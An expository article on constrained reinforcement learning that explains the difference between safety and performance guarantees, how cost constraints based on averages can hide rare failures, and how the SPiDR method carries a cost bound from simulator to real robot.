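# Safety Guarantees and Performance Guarantees in Constrained Reinforcement Learning

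## Background: reward, cost and the gap between simulator and reality

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the agent has to keep within a budget while it pursues the reward. Researchers use it where a mistake could hurt someone or break something, as with robots that work near people. In these settings, they usually train the agent in a simulator and then transfer it to the real machine. Some methods come with a proof that the cost will stay within budget after the transfer, but the proof may not cover how well the machine will do its job.

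### A warehouse robot

A small wheeled robot in a warehouse has to drive to one marked spot on the floor after another, all day, without touching the shelves. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments for studying this kind of problem, includes a nearly identical task.

At each step the robot is in a state, which consists of its position, its speed and its distance from the nearest shelves. It then takes an action, which here is how hard to drive and turn. A policy π is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and this rule is fixed after training. The dynamics p give the probability of each possible next state for a given state and action. The robot receives a reward of 1 whenever it reaches the marked spot and incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which it touches a shelf. Otherwise each is 0.

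Other costs are easy to write down. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) has costs for collisions, breaking a speed limit, rising above a set height, touching the ground with the wrong limb and leaving a permitted region.

Two totals summarise how a policy does over time:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, a shelf contact a hundred steps from now weighs about 0.37 as much as a contact now. A robot that touches a shelf at a steady rate of one step in a hundred has C = 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. So a budget of d = 1 allows roughly one contact per hundred steps, on average. (Whether an average is the right thing to limit is another matter.)

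States, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. Add a cost and a budget and the result is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The problem to solve is then:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

A policy that meets the constraint is called feasible, and the difference d − C(π) is its slack. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget, but one is enough for nearly everything that follows.

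### Why not simply subtract the cost?

Subtracting a penalty for each contact from the robot's reward and running ordinary reinforcement learning would be simpler, but the right penalty is hard to choose. In OpenAI's example, a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a penalty for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the penalty until the car meets it.

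In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue that nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce which level of safety. Too small a penalty yields an unsafe agent, while too large a penalty may yield one that learns nothing, and the range between them can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a region smaller than the circle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred very high costs, while with a coefficient of 5 it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward. This is one robot on one task, and a wider range of penalties may work on other tasks, but the designer cannot know this in advance.

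Ray and colleagues add that, below some level, reducing cost further usually doesn't make a system meaningfully safer. A budget sets that level explicitly, while a penalty has no equivalent threshold. They also expect cost functions to carry over between tasks. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is assembling.

They also address the objection that constraints may only move the problem from the reward to the cost function. Someone has to write the cost function, and a badly written one produces an unsafe agent just as a badly written reward does. They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human data, as they already do with rewards. This seems right as a defence of the method, but the objection still matters to anyone judging a guarantee, because a proof about shelf contacts does not protect a pedestrian if the cost function leaves pedestrians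 out.

Most solvers do use a fine, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, but they adjust it during training. They work with the combined objective L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d). For a fixed λ, maximising this over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, as Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) point out in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*. The solver improves the policy for a while, measures its cost, and replaces λ with λ + α(C(π) − d), or with 0 if that is negative, where α is a small step size. The fine therefore rises while the robot is over budget and falls while it is under. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) justifies this method. For each λ, L has a maximum over all policies. If at least one policy meets the constraint with room to spare, the smallest of these maxima,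 over all λ from 0 upwards, equals the best reward in the original constrained problem. This equality applies to the end of the process, and policies along the way can be well over budget, as Achiam and colleagues observed in their experiments.

### Training in one world, working in another

A robot that learns by trial and error makes mistakes, such as hitting shelves, that are better made in a simulator. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives this as one reason for using simulators and speed as the other. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) collects figures that show how much faster simulation can be. The RT-1 project spent 17 months and used 13 robots to record about 130,000 demonstrations, while another team ran thousands of simulated robots in parallel and trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under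 four minutes. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose.

The drawback is that the simulator is inaccurate. He and Xu note that motors, contacts and delays often behave differently in the real machine, and that rendered images often do not match what a camera records. In the notation of CMDPs, the simulator has dynamics p̂ and the real environment has dynamics p*, while the states, actions, reward and cost are the same in both. The difference between p̂ and p* is the sim-to-real gap. Suppose the simulated warehouse floor has more grip than the real one. The robot learns to brake 30 centimetres from a shelf, which is ample in the simulator, but on the real floor it needs 40. Although it stayed within its cost budget throughout training, it now hits shelves. It may also reach fewer marked spots, because it slides past them.

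Domain randomization is the standard remedy. The engineer trains the policy across many simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters, hoping that the real environment resembles one of them. According to He and Xu, the visual version began in 2017, when Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. In 2018, Peng and colleagues randomized dynamics by varying mass, friction, damping and delay, and a real robot could push objects using their policy without further training. Randomization is not always enough; in the same year, Tan and colleagues found that a policy for a four-legged robot transferred only after they had improved the simulator's model of its motors.

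As, Qu and colleagues (2025) describe a more basic safety problem in *SPiDR*. Plain domain randomization keeps the *average* cost across the simulators within budget, but the cost in the real world can still exceed it. Suppose the budget is 1, and half the simulated floors are grippy and give C = 0.2, while the other half are slippery and give C = 1.8. The average cost is 1, which meets the budget, but if the real floor is slippery, the real cost is 1.8. The real floor may also be worse than any of the simulated ones. In tests on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, policies trained with plain domain randomization met the constraint in simulation and broke it badly in reality.

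### Two guarantees, and a parked robot

Before switching on the real robot, an operator would want both a safety guarantee and a performance guarantee. A safety guarantee is a proof, under stated assumptions, that the cost in the real environment is within the budget. A performance guarantee is a proved lower limit on the reward there. The limit can be a fixed number or relative to a named policy, for which the best safe policy is a natural choice. B denotes the highest reward that any policy can earn under p* while keeping C(π) ≤ d, and ε denotes the acceptable shortfall from B.

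| | Safety guarantee | Performance guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | C(π) ≤ d under p* | J(π) ≥ B − ε under p* |
| For the warehouse robot | Shelf contacts stay within the budget | Deliveries come close to those of the best safe policy |
| If the robot stays parked | Holds, since C = 0 | Fails for any ε smaller than B, since J = 0 |

The last row shows that a policy can have a safety guarantee and still perform badly. The policy applies no power in any state, so the robot never touches a shelf. Its cost is 0 in the simulator, on the real floor, and on a floor twice as slippery, so the safety guarantee holds with the whole budget unused and can be proved in one line. But the robot also never reaches a marked spot, so its J is 0. A safe policy that reached one every 25 steps would have a J of about 3.5 at γ = 0.99.

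The example assumes that doing nothing is safe, which isn't true for a drone in mid-air or a car in the fast lane. A robot can also perform well but be unsafe, since one that takes every corner at full speed may earn more than B while knocking down the shelves.

Constrained training can drift towards a policy that avoids cost by doing little of its task. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, give a small example with a cost budget of zero. The reward lies in a second state, where one action is harmless and another can incur a cost. The ideal policy enters that state and takes the harmless action. Constrained policy optimization, the method of Achiam and colleagues, instead lowers its cost by avoiding the second state. If the initial policy enters half the time, the method can never earn more than half the available reward, even in its idealised form.

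Larger experiments show a similar pattern. Ray and colleagues tested several algorithms on 18 Safety Gym environments and scored them against PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the cost. With a Lagrange multiplier added, PPO exceeded the cost limit by only 2.6% as much as plain PPO did, and earned 24% as much reward. Constrained policy optimization exceeded the limit by 59% as much as plain PPO and earned 78% as much reward. Any safe policy would lose some of plain PPO's reward, because plain PPO earned part of it by running into things. These figures do not show how much of the lost reward a better safe policy could have recovered, because they do not include an estimate of B, and a guarantee that C(π) ≤ d would not provide one.

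### From Altman to safe transfer

The theory of CMDPs took its standard form in Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. When the sets of states and actions are finite and the dynamics are known, linear programming finds an optimal policy. Neither condition holds for a robot controlled by a neural network.

Constrained policy optimization, in 2017, was the first general-purpose method for such controllers with a guarantee at every update of the policy. Achiam and colleagues prove that after each update

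C(π) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · m / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits how far one update may move the policy, and m measures how much the new policy's choice of a single action can change the future cost, in the worst state. They prove a matching limit on how much reward an update can lose. So a cost guarantee and a reward guarantee stood side by side in the same paper. Both are loose: with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess over the budget is about 1,400 times m. In practice the method stayed much closer to the limit than that, at least on the authors' own tasks. On Safety Gym two years later, the simpler Lagrangian methods did better at keeping costs down. More to the point, both guarantees concern the environment in which the training takes place.

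Transferring a guarantee to a different environment became a separate research topic. One approach is the robust CMDP, in which the policy must satisfy the constraint for every dynamics in a set that the designer believes contains p*. Robust CMDPs are harder to solve than ordinary CMDPs, and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the equality behind the Lagrangian method can fail for them. Kitamura and colleagues still obtained guarantees of both safety and optimality for robust CMDPs in 2024, so a proof about reward is possible in principle.

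As and colleagues designed SPiDR to fit into ordinary training pipelines. It keeps domain randomization and adds a penalty to the simulated cost wherever the randomized simulators predict different next states. They prove that the resulting policy satisfies C(π) ≤ d under p*, and they call the transfer zero-shot because the policy trains on no data from the real environment. They state that the theorem does not capture the loss of reward that the penalty may cause. They rely on experiments to assess reward, and the results were good.

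Work in 2026 has also treated the two questions separately. Rabiei and colleagues bound the probability that a policy trained on a simplified model, of a quadrotor for example, stays safe on the full system. They had bounded the loss of reward in an earlier paper. Tangri and Calliess do not reason from the simulator. They use recordings of an older, safe policy in the real environment to test a new policy before it acts. The new policy passes if the test puts its cost within the limit, whatever its reward.

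## Reading the guarantee: what is being kept within the budget

The sentence "the policy satisfies the constraint" can be true of a warehouse robot that brushes a shelf a few times every day, or of one that works perfectly for thirty-nine days and spends the fortieth pushing against a shelf. To tell which, readers have to find out which quantity is limited, what the average is taken over, and what "with high probability" refers to, if it appears.

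### Which quantity has the limit

Most methods limit the expected discounted cost, C(π) ≤ d. This constraint is the first of seven kinds that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Benchmarks usually use the undiscounted total cost of an episode, K = c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{T−1}, where T is the number of steps. K varies from one episode to the next, and the constraint E[K] ≤ d limits only its mean.

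On Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, the usual settings are an episode length of T = 1,000 steps and a budget of d = 25. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, uses them on ten tasks, with a cost of 0 or 1 at each step. A policy with a total cost of 0 in 97.5% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest has a mean cost of 0.025 × 1,000 = 25, so it is feasible, although it breaks the rule at every step in one episode out of forty. A second policy with a cost of exactly 25 in every episode has the same mean. Lagrangian training treats the two alike because, as Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, it adjusts the penalty using only the gap between the mean cost and the budget.

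Other constraints separate the two policies. A whole-trajectory constraint limits the chance that anything goes wrong during a run:

P(sₜ is in the safe set for every t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ

Avoidance with probability one is stricter and has no end date:

P(sₜ is not a failure state, for every t) = 1

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) considers systems in which even one failure is unacceptable. Other guarantees keep a budget d but apply it to the worst episodes. If K is the cost of an episode, they can limit the conditional value at risk, CVaR₀.₁(K), which is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, to at most d. The budget can also apply to every episode, which requires P(K ≤ d) = 1.

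| Constraint | Costs 0 in 97.5% of episodes, 1,000 in the rest | Costs 25 in every episode |
|---|---|---|
| E[K] ≤ 25 | Met (25) | Met (25) |
| CVaR₀.₁(K) ≤ 25 | Broken (250) | Met (25) |
| P(K ≤ 25) = 1 | Broken (0.975) | Met (1) |
| P(no violation) ≥ 0.975 | Met (0.975) | Broken (0) |
| P(no violation) = 1 | Broken (0.975) | Broken (0) |

So the constraints cannot be ranked on a single scale from lax to strict. Which policy is safer depends on what one violation does. The steady policy is fine if a violation scuffs some paint, but much worse than the other policy if a violation can injure someone.

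Trained policies do have uneven costs across episodes. Tetteh and Fleming ran policies from five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, for 100 episodes each, and averaged the costs of the ten most costly episodes. In all nine combinations of algorithm and task that they report, that average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so they are poor examples of safety that holds only on average. The one good example is constrained policy optimization (CPO) on the simplest task. Its mean cost was 19 over all episodes and 139 over the most costly tenth, which produced almost three-quarters of the total cost. This result comes from three training runs.

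An uneven policy can even be optimal. In a small example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), going left earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right stops both. With a limit of 5 on expected damage, the optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Damage then averages 5, but it exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes and reaches 20 in about one in forty. If the limit must hold in every episode, the optimal policy goes left five times and then right. Both policies earn 5 on average, so the stricter constraint does not reduce the average reward here.

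The second policy has to keep track of the damage so far. Wachi and colleagues show that, in general, including the remaining budget in the state turns a limit on the total cost into a limit on the cost at each step. The remaining budget starts at b₀ = d and is updated by bₜ₊₁ = (bₜ − cₜ)/γ. The total discounted cost stays within d exactly when cₜ ≤ bₜ at every step.

Such a policy can be hard to learn. Tetteh and Fleming tried four ways of tightening the constraint, including adding the remaining budget to the state, on navigation tasks with many hazards. With all four, reward fell towards zero while the worst-tenth average stayed above roughly 130. On two simulated running tasks, several methods brought the worst-tenth average within budget and kept the reward. Their explanation is that a policy can control its worst episodes only where episodes that are both safe and rewarding are common.

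### From an average to a probability

One conversion from expected cost to the safety of a whole run does hold. Charge a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe state, and let N be the number of such steps in a run. N is a whole number, so any violation at all makes it at least 1. Therefore

P(any violation) = P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

and if E[N] ≤ δ, the probability of any violation is at most δ. Rabiei and colleagues rely on this step to turn a cost limit into a probability that a quadrotor stays inside its permitted region. The conversion is attractive because of a difficulty that *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) describes: engineers can estimate the probability of staying safe from experience, but have no straightforward way to optimise a policy for it. A sum of costs has the same form as a sum of rewards, so ordinary algorithms can handle it.

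The conversion is useful only for very small budgets. With d = 25, it gives an upper bound of 25 on the probability of a violation in an episode, and any budget of 1 or more is equally uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Guaranteeing that at least 97.5% of episodes are free of violations requires a budget of 0.025, a thousandth of the benchmark's. A budget of 25 does limit how often very high totals occur, since Markov's inequality gives P(K ≥ k) ≤ 25/k for any nonnegative cost. At most half of all episodes can have a total cost of 50 or more, and at most 2.5% can have a total of 1,000 or more, a limit the uneven policy reaches exactly.

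The conversion also works in only one direction. Suppose each failure leaves the robot stuck against a shelf for 100 steps. Then E[N] is 100 times the probability of failure, so meeting E[N] ≤ 0.025 means failing in at most one run in 4,000, when the aim was one in 40. For this reason, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the two constraints are not equivalent, and they extend a training method to constrain the probability directly. But in their experiments with a humanoid robot and a drone, the direct version tended to stall learning, possibly because it gives such a sparse signal, and they went back to a cumulative cost.

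### What discounting hides

The conversion needs an undiscounted count, but many theorems are about discounted cost. At γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 has weight 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066. If the warehouse robot drives for 500 steps without a violation and then leans on a shelf forever, its discounted cost is 0.0066/(1 − 0.99) = 0.66, which is within a budget of 1.

Mestres and colleagues work out what this does to the probability. They give each of the T + 1 steps an equal share of δ and discount these shares in the same way as the violations. If the policy meets the resulting constraint, the probability of any violation is at most κδ, where

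κ = (1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / ((T + 1)(1 − γ)γᵀ)

For T = 500, κ is about 1.3 at γ = 0.999 but about 30 at γ = 0.99, where a 1% tolerance becomes 30%. Dividing the budget by κ restores the original guarantee but makes the policy more cautious.

A paper may also use one sum in its theorem and another in training. Rabiei and colleagues prove their result for the undiscounted count. In training, they used γ = 0.994 and divided the cost by the number of steps before comparing it with δ, which is a much looser test than the one in the theorem. They counted failed episodes directly in simulation, so their experimental results don't depend on the looser test.

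Benchmark budgets need the same care because, according to Tetteh and Fleming, the standard implementations learn from discounted costs, while the evaluation adds up undiscounted ones. If a robot breaks the rule at a steady rate, 25 violations in 1,000 steps correspond to a discounted cost of 2.5 at γ = 0.99. A theorem with a discounted budget of 25 would therefore allow ten times that rate.

The discounted cost C(π) equals the expected total undiscounted cost of a run that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. With γ = 0.99, such a run lasts 100 steps on average, which may suit a robot that picks up one object but not one that works an eight-hour shift.

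### What the average runs over

The symbol E usually covers the starting state, the chance events in the environment and any randomness in the policy's own choices. It may also cover simulators or people. In each case there is a weaker statement and a stronger one:

E[C(π | z)] ≤ d, averaged over z

C(π | z) ≤ d, for every z

Here z is whatever varies, and C(π | z) is the expected cost for that particular value.

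The first average is over starting states, and it is 25 whether the uneven policy's bad episodes are scattered at random or all begin in the same loading bay. In the second case, though, someone who works beside that bay sees the robot fail every time it starts there.

Plain domain randomization relies on the weaker statement, which limits cost averaged across simulators, so low cost on grippy floors can offset high cost on slippery ones. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the policy to meet a tightened limit in each of a finite set of sampled dynamics. That limit still applies to expected cost, averaged over starting states and noise.

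The average can also run over users. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fine-tunes a language model with a reward that another model has learned from people's comparisons of answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) use a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. Their constraint is

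E[c(x, y)] ≤ d, with x from the prompt distribution and y from the model

where x is a prompt and y is the answer. One average covers all prompts, so a model can satisfy the constraint while it gives harmful answers to every question on some uncommon topic.

The problem is worse when costs can be negative, as they can here. An avoided shelf contact has a cost of 0, so it cannot offset one that happens, but an especially harmless answer to one user can offset a harmful answer to another. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this offsetting "safety compensation". In its example, the answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5, where anything above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though half of its answers are unsafe.

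Peng and colleagues also found this in a real model, whose average cost was below the limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer. They then replaced c with max(c, 0), so that safe answers could no longer offset unsafe ones in the average, and the number of unsafe answers fell. If the average of max(c, 0) is exactly 0, every answer is safe, except on a set of probability zero. Peng and colleagues consider such a model extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to find, and aim for safety on nearly all prompts.

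*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model would be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given level of harm. The constraint used in training is weaker, because it adds up the improvements at percentiles where the new model does better and leaves out the percentiles where it does worse. A large gain on mild harms could therefore hide a loss on severe ones. The distribution still pools all prompts.

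### What "with high probability" refers to

When Rabiei and colleagues write of safety with high probability, they mean the trajectories: out of many runs, a fraction of at least 1 − δ stays safe throughout. The same words in the 2025 paper on language models refer to the data. The guarantee there has the form

P( E[c(x, y)] ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the outer probability is over the dataset that the developers happened to collect. With δ = 0.1, the whole procedure would return a model with too high an average harm at most one time in ten. It does not follow that nine answers out of ten are harmless.

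The procedure trains a candidate model on one part of the data, under a stricter version of the constraint, and uses the rest as a safety test. From m test costs with mean c̄ and standard deviation s, it computes an upper bound on the true average, c̄ + t·s/√m, where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ. If the bound is within the limit, the procedure returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, it never returned an unsafe model. A procedure that failed 10% of the time would complete 30 trials without a failure only about 4% of the time, so this result supports the claim reasonably well.

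The guarantee has two weak points. First, it assumes, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge, that prompts after release come from the same distribution as before, but users who look for ways around the safeguards will change that distribution. Second, it relies on a t-test, which assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. This is reasonable for large samples unless rare, extreme costs dominate the average. One experiment set aside 4,000 examples for the safety test. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts would be absent from a test of that size about two times in three, and the bound would then not account for it.

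Some guarantees contain both kinds of probability. Mestres and colleagues can limit the chance of a violation during a run, which is a probability over trajectories. They prove that the policy stays close to that limit through K training updates with probability at least 1 − Kη, where η is the chance that the simulated runs behind any one update are misleading. With η = 0.001, this lower bound falls to zero after 1,000 updates. Reducing η takes few extra simulated runs, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of 1/η. Even so, their experiments used fewer runs than the theorem requires.

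The difference matters most when many machines share a policy. Suppose 1,000 robots each do one run. If the 2.5% is over trajectories, on average no more than 25 robots fail. If it is over training data, there is a 97.5% chance that the shared policy meets its limit, and a 2.5% chance that all 1,000 robots have a policy that breaks it by an amount the guarantee does not restrict.

### When an average is the right limit

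Expected cost remains the usual choice mainly because it is tractable, as the Lagrangian method shows. Wachi and colleagues list several algorithms for this problem with proofs of both safety and near-optimality. They report that most work on whole-trajectory constraints relies on approximations or strong assumptions, such as known linear dynamics. They add that requiring constraints to hold with probability one usually lowers the reward.

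A limit on the average also suits some costs. *OmniPiano* (2026), a set of piano-playing tasks for simulated robot hands, includes a budget for the total power the motors use in an episode. The electricity bill depends only on the total across all pieces, so light use in one piece can offset heavy use in another. Gearbox wear builds up in much the same way. By contrast, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The cost is again a sum, but the limit applies to each trip, because a car that meets it on average may still strand its driver on one trip in forty.

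The main objection is that an average permits rare catastrophes. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, complain that expected cost treats infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. Oh and colleagues argue that no budget above zero is acceptable where a single failure would be catastrophic. (They rely on a safety filter to prevent failures, and prove that a perfect one need not reduce the reward in the long run.)

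The objection is decisive against a budget of 25 for collisions with people. It is weaker against expected cost in general, because a designer can give the catastrophe its own cost, 1 if it happens and 0 if not, with a budget of 0.001. By the conversion above, its probability is then at most 0.001 per run. Training is difficult, however, because a policy that causes one catastrophe in a thousand runs gives the algorithm very little to learn from.

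Rabiei and colleagues note that a guarantee with probability one is generally impossible over an unlimited time if the noise has no upper bound, as with the normal distribution, because a gust strong enough to push the drone out of its region will eventually come. They therefore settle for a probability of 1 − δ over a fixed number of steps. Oh and colleagues keep probability one by assuming that a perfect filter exists, which for a drone in the wind means assuming a limit on the gusts.

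## How a safety guarantee is carried from simulator to reality

Training in a simulator measures cost only under the simulator's dynamics, p̂, so a proof about cost under the real dynamics, p*, needs a bound on the difference between them. SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, is a useful example of what this bound must contain because its central proof has only three inequalities.

### Accurate simulators and an unsafe policy

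An example from As and colleagues shows that plain domain randomization can fail even when every simulator is almost right. The example has three states, which can be pictured as places in a warehouse. A robot begins at a start position, makes one choice, and then stays for good in either a narrow aisle or a parking bay. On every step in the aisle, it earns a reward of 1 and scrapes a shelf, at a cost of 1. In the bay, reward and cost are both 0. The states lie on a line, with the start at 0, the aisle at 1 and the bay at 2.

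Action a₁ leads to the aisle with probability 1/2 + ε in every simulator and 1/2 + 2ε in reality. Action a₂ leads there with probability 1/2 in every simulator and 1/2 + ε in reality. (Here ε is an error in a probability, not a shortfall in reward.) With γ = 0.9, a robot that enters the aisle collects a cost of 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9, so the expected cost of an action is nine times its chance of leading to the aisle. For ε = 0.1 and a budget of d = 5.4, the numbers are:

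| Action | Chance of the aisle, simulators | Chance of the aisle, reality | Simulated cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.6 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| a₂ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

Reward and cost are equal in this example, so the best policy in simulation is the one whose cost equals the budget. Domain randomization therefore picks a₁, whose real cost exceeds the budget by 0.9. The only safe policy in reality is to take a₂ every time, because a₂ already has a real cost of 5.4 and taking a₁ even occasionally would break the constraint.

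With the grippy and slippery floors, the problem came from averaging over simulators that differed. Here the problem is that the simulators, which are identical, all err in the same direction. Averaging over them does no harm, and a stricter rule that imposed the budget in each simulator separately would also pick a₁. A proof by As and colleagues shows that the example works for every ε above 0 and up to 1/4, with the budget adjusted to match, so no accuracy short of perfection rules out a violation.

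The violation shrinks with the error, though. It equals 9ε, so at ε = 0.001 the real cost exceeds a budget of about 4.5 by only 0.009, which many operators would accept. To decide, they need to know how large the simulator's error is and how much an error of that size can add to the real cost.

### From simulated cost to real cost

SPiDR's Lemma 4.1 answers the question about cost, using two quantities.

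The first is the Wasserstein distance W(s, a) between the simulator's distribution over next states and the real one. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If both the simulator and reality are deterministic, it is the distance between the two next states. At the start position in the example, a₁ leads to the aisle with probability 0.6 and the bay with probability 0.4 in the simulator, but the real probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Matching them requires moving 0.1 of probability from the bay to the aisle, a distance of 1, so W = 0.1. W is also 0.1 for a₂. In the aisle and the bay, the simulator matches reality, so W = 0.

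The other quantity is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply a function can change. Let V*(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onwards, under the policy and the real dynamics. Its Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

|V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

for every pair of states. In the example V* is 10 in the aisle and 0 in the bay, one unit apart, and no other pair of states gives a steeper slope. So L = 10.

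One wrong prediction that moves probability over an average distance W changes the expected value of V* by at most L·W.

To get from one step to a whole run, imagine a run that follows the simulator for its first t steps and reality from then on. With t = 0 its expected cost is the real cost, and as t grows it approaches the simulated cost. Going from t to t + 1 replaces a single real transition with a simulated one. That changes the expected cost by at most γᵗ⁺¹·L·W, where W takes its value at the state and action that the simulated run has reached. Adding up all the replacements gives

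C(π) under p* ≤ C(π) under p̂ + γL · E[ W₀ + γW₁ + γ²W₂ + … ]

where Wₜ is the distance at step t and E averages over simulated runs. Averaging both sides over the randomized simulators gives Lemma 4.1.

In the example, only the first step has a nonzero W, so the added term is 0.9 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.9. The bounds are 5.4 + 0.9 = 6.3 for a₁ and 4.5 + 0.9 = 5.4 for a₂, which equal the real costs. Usually the bound is looser, because it adds up all the errors even though real errors can cancel, and because most errors do not push the robot in the direction that raises the cost most.

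Small errors add up quickly over long runs. Suppose γ = 0.99, L is 50 per metre for the warehouse robot, and the simulated and real next positions differ by 0.1 mm at every step. The added term is 0.99 × 50 × 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.5, which is half of a budget of 1. If the positions differ by 0.3 mm, the term is about 1.5, which exceeds the budget, so no policy could pass.

### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

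The lemma conveniently averages over states that the policy visits in the simulator, but L depends on the real dynamics. Swapping the roles of simulator and reality in the argument would replace V* with the simulated cost function, whose slope an engineer could estimate, but the average would then be over states that the real robot visits. The bound therefore depends on p* either way.

The existence of L is itself a strong assumption. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of argument in *MOPO* to penalise rewards when learning from recorded data, and they called the Lipschitz assumption "generally impossible to verify in our setting". The assumption fails for many natural costs. If touching a shelf costs 1 and stopping just short of it costs 0, V* generally jumps at the shelf's surface, and no finite L can bound a jump. The cost that As and colleagues used for their four-legged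 robot also jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint comes too close to its limit.

A designer can repair this by training on a smoother cost that is never lower than the original, for example one that rises steadily from 0 at 20 centimetres from the shelf to 1 on contact. A budget on the smoother cost also limits real contacts, although the robot is now penalised for near misses too. This cost rises by 5 per metre. If the distance between two runs that start close together is multiplied by at most b at each step, L is at most 5/(1 − γb), provided γb is below 1. With γ = 0.99, L is at most about 50 for a policy that keeps steering back on course with b = 0.91. With b = 1 the limit is 500, and once b exceeds about 1.01 the formula gives no limit. The guarantee is therefore hardest to carry over to machines that amplify small disturbances, such as a robot about to lose its balance.

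Yu and colleagues preferred a version that avoids L. If no step costs more than 1, V* lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so a wrong prediction can change the expected future cost by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. In the three-state example this gives 10 × 0.1, the same as L·W. But two deterministic predictions a tenth of a millimetre apart have a total variation distance of 1, the maximum, and at γ = 0.99 the resulting penalty would be 99 per step. The Wasserstein distance between them is only a tenth of a millimetre, which makes it much more useful for robots despite the extra assumption.

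### The penalised problem and its proof

The added term in the lemma is a discounted sum over steps, just like the cost. SPiDR therefore treats it as extra cost. With ξ standing for a simulator's physical parameters, the penalised cost is

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + γL · max W_ξ(s, a)

where the maximum is over all the simulators in the randomized range. The maximum is there because nobody knows the gap for any particular simulator. If C̃(π) is the expected discounted total of c̃, the problem to solve is

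maximise the average of J(π) over the simulators, subject to the average of C̃(π) ≤ d

Theorem 4.2 states that a solution to this problem satisfies C(π) ≤ d under p*. The proof is short:

C(π) under p* ≤ average simulated C(π) + average discounted total of γL·W_ξ, by the lemma

≤ average C̃(π), because the penalty uses the largest W_ξ

≤ d, because the policy meets the penalised constraint.

In the example, the penalised costs of a₁ and a₂ are 6.3 and 5.4, so penalised training must select a₂, the only safe policy.

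The theorem assumes that a solution exists. If no policy meets the penalised constraint, As and colleagues suggest improving the simulator or learning safely in the real environment. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses SPiDR to train the safe starting policies for a method that keeps learning after transfer. In simulated tests, the method stayed within its constraint while it learned.

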